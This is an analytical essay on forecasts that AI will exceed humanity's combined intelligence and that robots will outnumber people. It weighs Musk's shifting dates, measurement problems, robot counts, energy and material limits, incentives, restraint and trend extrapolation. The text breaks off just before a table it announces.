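# Forecasting the path to a world in which AI far exceeds human intelligence and robots outnumber people

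## What is predicted, and how anyone could tell that it had come true

Two long-run predictions often appear together. One is that artificial intelligence (AI) will exceed the intelligence of all people combined, and the other is that robots will outnumber people. Elon Musk is the best-known advocate of both, though the ideas are much older than his companies. He founded the AI company xAI and is chief executive of Tesla, which is developing Optimus, a humanoid robot (one of roughly human shape, with arms and usually legs). He therefore sells, or hopes to sell, what he predicts will become abundant.

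The mathematician I. J. Good set out the core argument in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that the first ultraintelligent machine would appear in the twentieth century. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing speed needed to match a human brain, projected the fall in computing prices forward, and expected robots of human intelligence to be common within fifty years. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived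 before 2005 or after 2030.

Good compared the machine with any one person, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil compared it with all of humanity. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that the machine intelligence created in the year 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. Musk has made both comparisons, and reports of his remarks sometimes confuse them.

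### What Musk has said, and when

Musk made the claim about robots first, and did not say when it would come true. At Tesla's investor day in March 2023, he said there might be more than one humanoid robot for every human, as Prakash (2023) reported in *Elon Musk says that A.I. ‘humanoid robots’ will eventually outnumber people*.

In April 2024 Musk told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) also paraphrases, but does not quote, a forecast that AI would be smarter than every human on earth within five years. That could mean smarter than each person individually or smarter than everyone combined. By late 2026 the second reading had become established, and AzerNEWS's *Elon Musk predicts humanoid robots will surpass human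 capabilities* presents the 2024 remark as a forecast about the combined capabilities of all humans.

The forecast of five to ten humanoids per person dates from 17 June 2025, when Musk spoke in San Francisco at the AI Startup School, an event run by the start-up investor Y Combinator. Founderboat's *AI superintelligence, first principles thinking, and the future of civilization* summarises the talk, in which he also expected digital superintelligence (AI far beyond any human) as early as 2025 or 2026. In November 2026 the Azerbaijani news site Minval presented the same ratio as a current opinion. It was repeating the 2025 forecast, because it places the remark in a conversation with Y Combinator's head, Garry Tan, at the AI Startup School, and also reports a remark from the 2025 talk about Mars becoming self-sufficient in some thirty years.

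At Davos on 22 January 2026 (Brezar, 2026, *Elon Musk predicts robot-majority future in first Davos appearance*), Musk said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year and no later than the next, and smarter than all of humanity collectively by 2030 or 2031, according to the World Economic Forum transcript. He also predicted that robots would outnumber people, but didn't name a year. On 5 February (Ma, 2026, *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*), he said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that AI would exceed the sum of all human intelligence in five or six years, and that the human share of intelligence would at some point fall below 1%. In July he told The Economist that AI may exceed that sum "in around five years" (The Indian Express, *Elon Musk says AI could surpass human intelligence in 5 years*).

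| Said in | AI smarter than any one person | AI beyond all people together |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | end of 2025 | 2029, if the paraphrase means everyone together |
| January 2026 | end of 2026, at latest 2027 | 2030 or 2031 |
| February 2026 | no date given | 2031 or 2032 |
| July 2026 | no date given | about 2031 |

Between April 2024 and July 2026, Musk's date for the larger claim moved about two years later, so it stayed about five years away throughout. His date for the smaller claim slipped too. By his own reckoning the 2025 date failed, since in January 2026 he still placed the event in the future. A forecast whose date keeps moving later can still come true, but it gives little information about when. His dates have not always moved later, however. Before April 2024, as Morris notes, he had put "full" general AI at 2029. (General AI, often called AGI, is AI that can do people's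 cognitive work at a competitive cost; Musk uses the term more loosely.)

In October 2024 Musk told the Future Investment Initiative, a conference in Riyadh, that there would be at least 10 billion humanoid robots by 2040, more than the number of people. In May 2026 he told Forbes that there would be at least 100 million within five years and perhaps a billion, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031* (2026). On 1 September, speaking by video to a meeting of G20 innovation ministers, he said he expected well over a billion in ten years, as Gomez (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says robots could outnumber humans*. His reason was that robots will start to build robots, very slowly at first and then explosively; he thought the estimate somewhat conservative and said he would bet a lot of money on it, according to Carrasco (2026) in *Elon Musk*.

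Later that month Musk extended the series for the Chinese broadcaster CCTV, predicting at least a billion humanoids within ten years, 10 billion in fifteen and 100 billion in twenty (Jin, 2026, *Миллиард роботов в течение 10 лет, 100 миллиардов — через 20 лет*). He derived the later figures by assuming that the number of humanoids roughly doubles each year. But five annual doublings would multiply the number by 32, while his milestones multiply it by ten every five years, which corresponds to a doubling time of about eighteen months. This small discrepancy moves the date at which robots outnumber people by more than a year.

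Most of these statements also have conditions that headlines omit. At Davos, Musk predicted a robot majority as part of what he described as the benign scenario. On the podcast, he said the human share would shrink if current trends continued, and in July he predicted abundance if humanity avoided major global conflicts. Because these forecasts are conditional, a war or a halt to AI development would not refute them.

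### Why nobody can add up human intelligence

Musk's statement to The Economist reached readers in several versions. Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) reports a prediction that "AI compute" will exceed the sum of all human intelligence. The Hungarian daily Népszava, in *Elon Musk* (2026), explains that sum as knowledge, behaviour, culture and whatever else belongs to the concept. Bersin, in *Elon Musk Believes AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence In Five Years*, objects that intelligence has four parts (horsepower, information, judgement and wisdom) and that AI may fall well short on some of them. These are different predictions, and the first could come true in a year when the others were plainly false.

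There is no agreed way to measure whether AI far exceeds human intelligence. An IQ score is a person's standing relative to others of the same age, with the average set at 100. The scale has no true zero and no units that can be added, so two people who score 100 do not have a combined intelligence of 200, and the scores of all eight billion people have no meaningful total.

Minds don't add up in practice either. A group's ability depends on how the task combines its members' abilities, a point the psychologist Ivan Steiner developed in *Group Process and Productivity* (1972). When people shovel snow, the result is close to the sum of their efforts. When they face a riddle whose answer everyone recognises on hearing it, the result depends on the best member, and the others add little except more chances of finding the answer. When any single error ruins the product, the result depends on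 the weakest member. In the riddle case, if each person has an independent chance *p* of finding the answer, the chance that at least one of *n* people finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million, a million people have about a 63% chance, but if *p* is zero, even eight billion people have no chance. The chances of people who went to similar schools and read the same books are not independent, so extra people help less than the formula suggests.

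In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played a single game over the internet against more than 50,000 people in over 75 countries, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. Kasparov won, so on that task tens of thousands of people together did worse than one person.

Division of labour lets a group do things that none of its members could do alone. No single person knows how to make a jet engine from ore, but an industry does it routinely. Humanity working together, with its libraries and laboratories, is far more capable than its cleverest member, so "smarter than all of humanity collectively" is a much harder target than "smarter than any human". The combined ability of many copies of an AI system is also hard to judge, since a million copies of one model share its blind spots. Anyone making a fair comparison would also have to decide whether the humans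 may use AI.

Three yardsticks could give the claim some content.

Computing capacity is the easiest to observe, because chips can be counted. On the podcast Musk asked how many petawatts of intelligence would be silicon rather than biological, which suggests that he sometimes measures intelligence by electrical power. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so 8.3 billion brains use roughly 166 gigawatts. Dwarkesh Patel, one of the two interviewers on Cheeky Pint, put the world's AI computing at perhaps 20 to 25 gigawatts in early 2026, and Musk expected that five years later a few hundred gigawatts a year would be going into orbit. On those figures AI would pass humanity at about the time he predicts. But power measures only energy use, and an electric kettle draws as much as a hundred brains. Counting calculations is better, but it requires an estimate of brain-equivalent compute, the computing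 speed thought sufficient to match one brain. Published estimates differ by several powers of ten, and if computing capacity doubles every year, a thousandfold error shifts the date at which AI passes humanity by ten years. Whatever the unit, the total includes idle chips and chips running poor software.

Useful work is closer to what most people care about. In a November 2026 interview with the investor Ron Baron, reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *Он не уходит в отпуск, не ходит в туалет, не обедает* (2026), Musk estimated that 20 to 30 million humanoids could match the output of the whole US economy, because each would work all 168 hours of the week and produce about five times as much as a person. Dividing 168 by five gives a working week of just under 34 hours, so the factor of five is only the ratio of hours. The estimate depends on a robot matching a person hour for hour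 at every job and losing no time to charging or repair. Thirty million robots would then do the work of 150 million people, slightly fewer than the number of Americans with jobs.

Work is hard to measure by its market value because prices fall as a thing becomes plentiful. Musk gives the example of skyscrapers once full of human "computers", all of whom a laptop with a spreadsheet can now replace. Machines overtook the whole human race in volume of arithmetic decades ago, but hardly anyone noticed a milestone, because arithmetic became nearly free and people moved to other work. If AI comes to do most of the thinking, an economist who adds up its output at market prices could likewise find a modest figure, while one who values it at the old human wage could find an absurdly large one.

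The last test is whether AI can solve what all people together cannot, and it fits the wording at Davos best. A convincing case would be an AI system solving a problem that many capable, well-funded and organised people had worked on for decades, without their help. Few problems have had that much attention, so a solution often shows only that nobody had tried hard enough. Success in one field is also not evidence of ability in others. Evidence could accumulate field by field, but it would have to cover tasks such as running a company or ending a war, where success takes years to recognise and people disagree about what it is.

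Of the three tests, computing capacity would probably be met first and be the least informative. The useful-work test would be the best way to settle an argument, provided the parties agree beforehand on a list of tasks and on prices. Musk's forecast includes neither.

### What counts as a robot

With a fixed definition, robots are easier to count than intelligence is to measure. The International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 8373 defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with actuators (motors or other moving parts) and some degree of autonomy, which moves about, handles objects or positions them. A welding arm in a car factory and a vacuum cleaner that finds its own way round a flat both qualify, but a dishwasher does not. Drones seem to qualify if they plan their own flight, but not if they are under constant remote control. Software agents don't qualify, however capable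 they are, because they have no body, although Musk grouped them with robots when he told CCTV that one person would eventually direct thousands of physical robots and digital agents.

The standard also defines a narrower category, the industrial robot, as a reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes of motion, for use in industrial automation. This is the only kind of robot with a long and careful statistical series. International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* gives a working stock of 5 million at the end of 2025, up 9% in a year, and DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja* gives a more exact figure of nearly 5.08 million. The count is partly an estimate, because the federation assumes that each robot leaves service after twelve years. The federation reports on service robots, which clean, carry or assist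 outside manufacturing, in a separate release, *Weltweiter Absatz professioneller Service-Roboter steigt um 24 Prozent*.

Nobody publishes a comparable total for robots of every kind, and household machines would dominate it. Makers ship roughly 20 million robot vacuum cleaners a year. If each lasts five years, about 100 million are in use, some twenty times the industrial stock. The total also depends on whether cars count. Musk has called self-driving Teslas "robots on wheels", and he expects the company to have 10 million cars on the road soon. Counting them as robots would add a fleet twice as large as the world's stock of industrial robots.

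Counts of humanoids also depend on which machines are included. The federation counted about 7,000 sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use. InternetUA's *Маск прогнозує 100 млрд людиноподібних роботів* (2026) points out that this figure leaves out consumer and military models. According to EconoTimes, the consultancy Frost & Sullivan counted 35,000 for the same year and 36,000 for the first half of 2026. The half-year total includes small, wheeled and pre-programmed machines, and only 6,000 were full-size robots with AI control.

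The human side of the comparison is simple. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* implies about 8.3 billion people in 2026 and projects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then a slight decline to 10.2 billion in 2100. Today that makes some 1,600 people for each industrial robot. The projected growth in population is less than a third of one doubling, so if the robot stock doubled every year it would delay the crossing by about four months. The choice of what to count can move it by seventy years, as some deliberately crude extrapolations show:

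| What counts | Starting stock | Assumed growth | Robots outnumber people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 5.08 million | 9% a year, as in 2025 | in the 2110s |
| Industrial robots and robot vacuum cleaners | about 105 million | 9% a year | around 2080 |
| Humanoids, broadly defined | about 70,000 (sales since January 2025) | doubling every year | around 2043 |
| Humanoids, on Musk's September figures | a billion in 2036 | tenfold every five years | around 2041 |

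The dates in the first two rows are probably too late if robots become much more useful, and the third row assumes seventeen annual doublings from a very small base. For Musk's forecast of a billion humanoids by September 2036 to come true, the stock must grow from 70,000 by a factor of about 2.5 every year, which is faster than the annual doubling he mentions. In May he said a billion might exist by 2031, and annual doubling after that would bring the crossing forward to 2034. His statements within five months therefore allow dates for the crossing that are seven years apart.

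The number of robots is also a poor guide to their effects. A hundred million robot vacuum cleaners have changed rather little, but if a humanoid did the work of five people, a billion humanoids would do the work of five billion, more than the roughly 3.6 billion people who have jobs. On Musk's numbers, robots would do more work than people by 2036, about five years before they outnumbered them.

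### The endpoint and the path

At Davos, Musk predicted a world with more robots than people. Minutes later, Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, asked him to look ten or twenty years out, and Musk answered that he did not know what would happen in ten years. The two statements are consistent, because a forecaster can be fairly sure of the endpoint (the eventual state of affairs) while having little idea of the path (the order, speed and dates of the steps that lead there).

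A simple model shows how the two come apart. Musk describes factory output as S-shaped: agonisingly slow at first, then exponential, then level. Suppose the robot stock (the number of robots in working use, as distinct from the number made each year) follows the same shape:

*N*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *K* is the ceiling, *r* the early rate of growth and *t*₀ the moment when the stock reaches half its ceiling. The endpoint claim requires only that *K* exceed the number of people, while *r* and *t*₀ describe the path. The number of humanoids would have to double 17 times to match the human population. That would take 17 years if the doubling time is one year and 85 if it is five, so a forecaster who confused the two rates would be wrong about the date by 68 years but still right about the endpoint.

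That is why an endpoint may be easier to forecast. But the same model also raises the main objection. Early on, when *N* is tiny beside *K*, curves with very different ceilings look almost identical, so we cannot tell from the present growth of humanoid sales whether the stock will level off at ten million or ten billion. Confidence about the ceiling has to come from other evidence, such as physics, costs or what people will want. A stock of ten billion would also be demanding to maintain, since if each robot lasts ten years, makers must replace a billion of them every year.

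In late 2026, the AI half of the path is much further along than the robot half. The strongest AI systems solve mathematics problems that specialists had failed to solve, handle a large share of routine programming, and can work for hours on tasks with a clear test of success. People still choose the aims of long, loosely specified projects and often have to step in. These systems have broader knowledge than any individual, but they cannot do every desk job. As for robots, buyers used many of the humanoids sold in 2025 to generate training data for AI models, according to DCNews, and car makers testing humanoids typically used fewer than ten.

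Late in November Musk commented on a letter to investors from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a hedge fund. Aschenbrenner had suggested that robots might mine gold from asteroids by the early 2030s. According to AzerNEWS, Musk agreed that superintelligence and robots will vastly outperform people in every field, then added that the precise timing of investment decisions is extremely important. Most of the difficulty for investors is in predicting the path to that outcome, and the same is true for anyone planning a career or a pension system. No observation can refute a forecast without a date, such as the 2023 remark about more than one humanoid per person. The first dated forecast of robot numbers that can be tested is the Forbes interview's figure of 100 million humanoids, due in May 2031.

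## Arguments from physical limits and incentives

Nobody can predict the eventual number of robots from today's sales, so people who are confident of the endpoint usually argue from three premises. The laws of physics allow machines that out-think people and machines that do physical work. People have strong incentives to build both, and no obstacle looks permanent. If these premises hold, a forecaster can be confident of the endpoint without knowing which route will lead to it.

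### Predicting the destination but not the journey

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) points out that distant events can be easier to predict than nearer ones. We may have no idea where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, yet be fairly sure that she will have arrived by the fifth hour. His technological completion conjecture applies this idea to technology. He suggests that humanity will eventually acquire every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide, as long as research and development do not effectively stop. Funding decisions change the order in which capabilities arrive, but a neglected one still arrives eventually, either by an indirect route or because better tools and theory have made it achievable with very little effort.

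Bostrom doesn't claim that the conjecture must be true. A capability could be consistent with physics and still be too difficult for any amount of effort, or people could never develop a technology within their reach. Research could also stop, for instance because humanity dies out. The worry about difficulty is weakest for the two capabilities at issue here, because biology already provides examples. The human body thinks, walks, climbs and handles tools on an average of about 100 watts. Nothing in known physics makes the brain the best possible thinking device. It has to fit inside a skull, and its nerve signals travel at no more than about 120 metres per second, while a data centre has neither restriction. Nobody knows how much better than the brain a machine could be, but AI could exceed humanity in total computing capacity through numbers alone, even if no single system were better than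 a person.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, also separate easy predictions from hard ones. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they point out that a person would have to play chess at least as well as the program Stockfish 17 to predict its moves, but anyone can predict that it will beat them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that as an AI gets smarter, it becomes harder to predict what it will do but easier to predict that it will reach its goal.

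The example works because Stockfish has one known aim and a long record of winning. No single actor is working towards a robot majority, so the economic version of the argument relies on incentives instead. Climate forecasts are a closer comparison. A climate scientist can estimate the average temperature in 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now, because the average depends on how much heat the Earth absorbs and loses. But it also depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit, so climate scientists give a separate estimate for each of several emission scenarios. Forecasts about robots likewise depend on choices, which we know much less well than the physics.

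### Energy and materials for a robot per person

Simple arithmetic can show whether a robot for each of the world's 8.3 billion people is physically possible. In his technical series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates that a working humanoid uses about 1 kilowatt. That seems cautious, because other figures are lower. Tesla said in 2022 that its prototype drew about 100 watts sitting and 500 watts walking briskly, and the think tank RethinkX, in *How much electricity would a billion robots require*, assumes 10 kilowatt-hours a day, or just over 400 watts on average. The world generated nearly 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 3.5 terawatts, according to the energy think tank Ember.

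These figures leave out the robots' thinking, which in Binder's model happens in data centres, on servers that each draw about 12 kilowatts. Binder uses the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate that matching a human brain takes a million billion calculations per second. One server can do about thirty times that, enough for about thirty robots, so each robot's share of the power is about 400 watts.

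A 60-kilogram robot would be heavier than Unitree's child-sized G1, at about 35 kilograms, and lighter than Tesla's 2022 prototype, at 73 kilograms. The world produces close to 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year, according to the World Steel Association.

| For 8.3 billion humanoids | Total | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies, at 1 kilowatt each | 8.3 terawatts | 2.4 times world electricity output |
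| Bodies, at 10 kilowatt-hours a day each | 3.5 terawatts | about equal to world electricity output |
| AI in data centres, at 0.4 kilowatts each | 3.3 terawatts | slightly below world electricity output |
| Mass, at 60 kilograms each | 0.5 billion tonnes | about a quarter of a year's steel output |

The third row is also relevant to the prediction about intelligence. One artificial brain-equivalent per person would take about 277 million servers. At Binder's figure of $425,000 each, including buildings, they would cost about $118 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. But Carlsmith's range extends from a hundredth to a hundred times his central estimate, so the power needed could be anywhere from 33 gigawatts to 330 terawatts. Computing therefore adds the most uncertainty to the energy check, far more than the motors do.

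Even so, sunlight is ample. The Earth intercepts about 174,000 terawatts, some 21,000 times the 8.3 terawatts that the robots would use at 1 kilowatt each. At Davos, according to the World Economic Forum transcript, Musk said that a square of solar panels 160 kilometres on a side could supply all the electricity that the United States uses, about 500 gigawatts on average. At the same output per square kilometre, supplying the robots would take about 425,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of California. Many real solar farms produce less than half as much per square kilometre, but even three times that area would be under 1% of the world's land.

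The materials look even easier to supply. One robot per person would weigh perhaps a quarter as much in total as the world's roughly 1.5 billion motor vehicles. If each robot lasted ten years, replacements would take about 50 million tonnes of material a year, equal to under 3% of steel output. Scarcer materials could still run short, but if each robot contained 3 kilograms of copper, for instance, the whole stock would need 25 million tonnes, slightly more than a year's mining and about 2.5% of known reserves.

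### How many robots the Earth could carry

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, roughly estimates the maximum number of robots. The paper assumes that energy will run short before raw materials do, that robots get 5% of the roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reaching the Earth, and that a humanoid could run on 100 watts, as a human body does. The robots' share would be 10¹⁶ watts, enough for 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) robots, or about 12,000 per person.

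That total is generous because only about half of sunlight reaches the ground. Panels that turned a fifth of that light into electricity would have to cover more than half of the planet, including the oceans, to supply enough power. If each robot used 1 kilowatt, the total would also fall by a factor of ten. But robots could outnumber people with far fewer than that. At the yield Musk assumes, panels on 1% of the land could run 29 billion humanoids at 1 kilowatt each, more than three per person.

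Musk's own argument relies on the energy available in space. He said at Davos that the Sun makes up 99.8% of the solar system's mass, and that its share of all energy would still round up to 100% even if people burned Jupiter in a fusion reactor. He wants to put AI on solar-powered satellites, where he expects each panel to produce five times as much power as on the ground. The Sun emits about two billion times the energy that the Earth intercepts, so he is right that energy does not tightly limit either prediction.

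In the same talk, Musk named electricity as the limiting factor for AI, because supply outside China grows by at most 4% a year. If world electricity output grew at that rate, it would take about 31 years to cover today's uses and power robots drawing 8.3 terawatts.

### Why people would want to build them

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) describes accelerating physical production, in which robots and automated factories make more of themselves. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. The incentive would remain even if these numbers were far off, since a robot that was three times the price and worked half the hours would pay for itself in about eight months. But the robot has to do the job as well as the person, and Binder starts from an AI that can already do people's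 cognitive work.

The six-week payback period applies only to the first robots. As robots compete with people and with one another, the price of an hour's labour falls and each further robot earns less. If a $30,000 robot lasts ten years and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an hour of its time costs about 44 cents before repairs, interest and computing. Buyers would keep adding robots as long as they had work worth more than that. The number they end up buying therefore depends on how much such work exists, which can't be worked out from the payback period.

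Governments have motives for building robots that depend less on demand for goods. Binder thinks a fully automated economy could double its output every year. At that rate, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival, including weapons. Even a country with all the goods it wanted might build more robots because its rival was building them. Forethought also expects rival states to compete in this way, and gives the prospect of relieving hunger and disease as another motive.

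### Why possible machines might stay few

A user of the Effective Altruism Forum who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. Bostrom similarly concedes that people may obtain a capability and never use it. Airlines flew passengers on Concorde from 1976 to 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it, because most passengers preferred a cheap ticket to a fast flight. The case for robots is stronger because they would make most things cheaper, but it still depends on how many robots people would find useful.

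Musk predicted at Davos that robots would satisfy every human want. If so, demand for robots has a limit, which could be lower than one per person. In Binder's model, one humanoid replaces about four full-time workers. At that ratio, 900 million humanoids could do all 3.6 billion of today's jobs, which is about one robot for every nine people. Binder also estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Ten times the output would take 9 billion robots at the same ratio, slightly more than the number of people. This calculation is very crude, since many jobs aren't physical and better machines would get more done. But it suggests that replacing human labour wouldn't be enough for robots to outnumber people, and that people would also have to consume far more than they do now.

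Ownership could raise the number of robots even if they do little extra work. Most cars are parked for most of the day because their owners like to have one at hand. Musk expects everyone to want a robot to watch the children, look after the pets or care for elderly parents, and a household robot would count toward the total even if it sat idle most of the time.

The number of robots also depends on their form. One excavator does the digging of dozens of labourers, so replacing workers does not require one machine for each. Binder expects much of an automated workforce to consist of factory arms and self-driving excavators and cranes, and he notes that a delivery company would do better to buy autonomous vans than humanoid drivers. Forethought thinks that many early robots may be humanoid, because most equipment suits human workers, but that later designs will drop the human shape. Large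 machines would lower the count, but Forethought also foresees an eventual stage of microscopic machines, which would raise it so far that comparing it with the number of people would mean little. It is therefore safer to forecast how much physical work machines will do than how many machines there will be.

### Whether restraint could last

Forethought accepts that people may choose not to automate all physical labour. Binder agrees that regulation would slow the spread of robots, but thinks stopping it altogether would be very hard because an automated economy could develop almost anywhere. If one American state banned the robots, investors would go to another. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would gain a vastly larger industrial base. If both gave them up, they would have to stop every other country from using them too, and any country that did use them would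 be far richer within a few years. Binder concludes that someone would allow them. In the interview with Forethought, he also argued that competition makes restraint unstable.

Events in 2026 fit this reply, but they are weak evidence for it because no major government tried to impose a lasting ban. Binder mentions that the US government briefly put export controls on Claude Fable 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, days after its release. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to call for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month and said it would resume once it was confident of additional safeguards. Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls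 and outside auditors. The same week, the Associated Press reported that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. The United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI but did not agree to limit it. These steps affect how fast and how carefully companies proceed, but even if everyone complied, none would cap AI's eventual abilities or the number of robots.

Binder's reply is less convincing where he assumes that almost any country could go ahead alone. A handful of firms make the most advanced chips, and they depend on lithography machines made by a single Dutch company, ASML. While that remains true, a few governments acting together could deny the technology to the rest. Nuclear weapons are a partial precedent, since only nine states have them eighty years after the first test, though many more could build them. Still, those nine states did acquire them, and Binder's argument requires only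 one country to go ahead.

Restraint could also last if one country imposed it on the others. If a two-year lead means four times the production, as in his figures, the leading country might grow strong enough to forbid robots everywhere else. It would presumably keep its own robots, and its government would then decide whether the world had more robots than people.

### Why no date follows

Binder writes that nobody knows whether general AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and he considers a few years of slow adoption negligible compared with that gap. People who see AI as a normal technology expect adoption alone to take decades. Neither the Sun's output nor a six-week payback period helps to choose between these views, because the premise that no obstacle is permanent doesn't establish how long the obstacles will last.

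Suppose the last obstacle has the same chance *h* of being overcome each year. The chance of reaching the endpoint within *T* years is then 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ, which approaches 1 as *T* grows for any *h* above zero. Forecasters who assume different values of *h* can therefore agree that the endpoint will eventually arrive but disagree about when. The median wait is about 7 years if *h* is 10%, 69 years if it is 1%, and nearly 700 years if it is 0.1%.

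The endpoint is certain to arrive eventually only if *h* does not dwindle. If *h* starts at 10% and halves every year, perhaps because a ban becomes entrenched, the chance that the endpoint ever arrives is only about 19%. Binder's claim that the temptation to allow robots would never fade is in effect a claim that *h* will not dwindle.

Bostrom's proviso that research continues also affects the forecast. If *h* is the yearly chance of reaching the endpoint and *c* is the yearly chance that civilisation collapses or abandons research for good, the chance that the endpoint comes first is roughly *h* / (*h* + *c*). With *c* at 0.2%, that is about 83% if *h* is 1%, but only 33% if *h* is 0.1%. Whether the world reaches the endpoint therefore depends partly on the path, because a slower path leaves more time for civilisation to collapse or abandon research.

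## Extending measured trends in AI

Arguments from physics and incentives don't give a date, so forecasters usually get one by fitting a trend to years of measurements and extending it. One advantage of this method is that people have extrapolated technology trends often enough for researchers to check how wrong the results tend to be.

### How the error grows

Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, is the best-known trend of this kind. Many other technologies have become cheaper at a fairly steady percentage rate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, describe such a trend as a random walk with drift:

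*y*(*t* + 1) = *y*(*t*) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Here *y* is the logarithm of cost, *μ* is the drift (the average yearly change) and *n* is a random shock with variance *K*². Each year starts from where the last one ended, so the shocks accumulate.

A forecaster doesn't know the drift and has to estimate it by averaging the last *m* yearly changes. A forecast *τ* years ahead then goes wrong for two reasons. Future shocks add *K*² to the variance each year. The estimated drift is also slightly off, and the forecaster repeats that mistake every year, which contributes *K*²*τ*²/*m*. Together:

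variance of the error = *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The two terms are equal when *τ* = *m*, so when a forecast looks further ahead than the data reach back, most of its likely error comes from error in the estimated trend. Suppose shocks typically move the cost by about 20% a year. With five years of data, a typical forecast is wrong by a factor of 1.9 after five years, 3 after ten and 7 after twenty. With twenty years of data, the factor after twenty years is only 3.5.

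Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies by hindcasting. They used only the data available at a past date to forecast the years that followed, then compared the forecasts with what happened. After they adjusted for each technology's volatility and let shocks carry over from one year to the next, the errors for very different technologies followed the same distribution. This is good evidence that the size of the error is predictable. But they left out technologies without a significant trend, and their data describe costs, while nobody has a comparable record for measures of machine intelligence.

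An alternative is to tie cost to production instead of time. Under Wright's law, also called the experience curve, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. If *x* is the number of units ever made, unit cost is proportional to *x*^(−*w*), so a *w* of 0.32 means each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. Theodore Wright described the pattern for aircraft in 1936.

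Lafond and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, ran hindcasts with both laws and found Wright's only slightly better than Moore's. An earlier comparison, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), also put Wright's law narrowly ahead. In the 2017 hindcasts, the two laws' forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. This is unsurprising, because if production grows exponentially, a cost that falls with production also falls exponentially with time. If production stalled, Moore's law would still predict cheaper machines, while Wright's would predict that costs stop falling.

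### When AI chips could match all human brains

One version of Musk's July forecast, that "AI compute" will exceed the sum of human intelligence, is specific enough to test by extrapolation. The calculation requires the computing speed equivalent to one brain, the number of AI chips and how fast that number is growing.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the answer. One method counts signals. A brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and an average cell fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If reproducing the effect of each signal takes between 1 and 100 arithmetic operations, a brain is equivalent to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than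 not that 10¹⁵ is enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. At 10¹⁵ each, the brains of 8.3 billion people are equivalent to 8.3 × 10²⁴ operations a second.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates the number of AI chips from company accounts and analysts' reports. Its *AI Chip Sales* converts every chip to H100-equivalents by comparing its 8-bit operations per second with those of the H100, the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ of these operations per second, or two brain-equivalents on Carlsmith's central figure. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* gives a world total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026, or about 40 million brain-equivalents, roughly the population of Canada. The stock would have to grow about 205-fold to match the world's population.

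The growth rate depends on which years one fits. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's total computing power grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019, and later that the total for all major designers grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the stock tripled in 2025. Growth may have eased a little since then, as Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists a 2.6-fold increase in a year, as of November 2026. Quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI finds some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant.

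If the stock triples every year, the wait is ln 205 / ln 3, or about 4.8 years, and AI chips match all human brains in early 2031. This is almost exactly Musk's date. The match is less impressive once the inputs vary:

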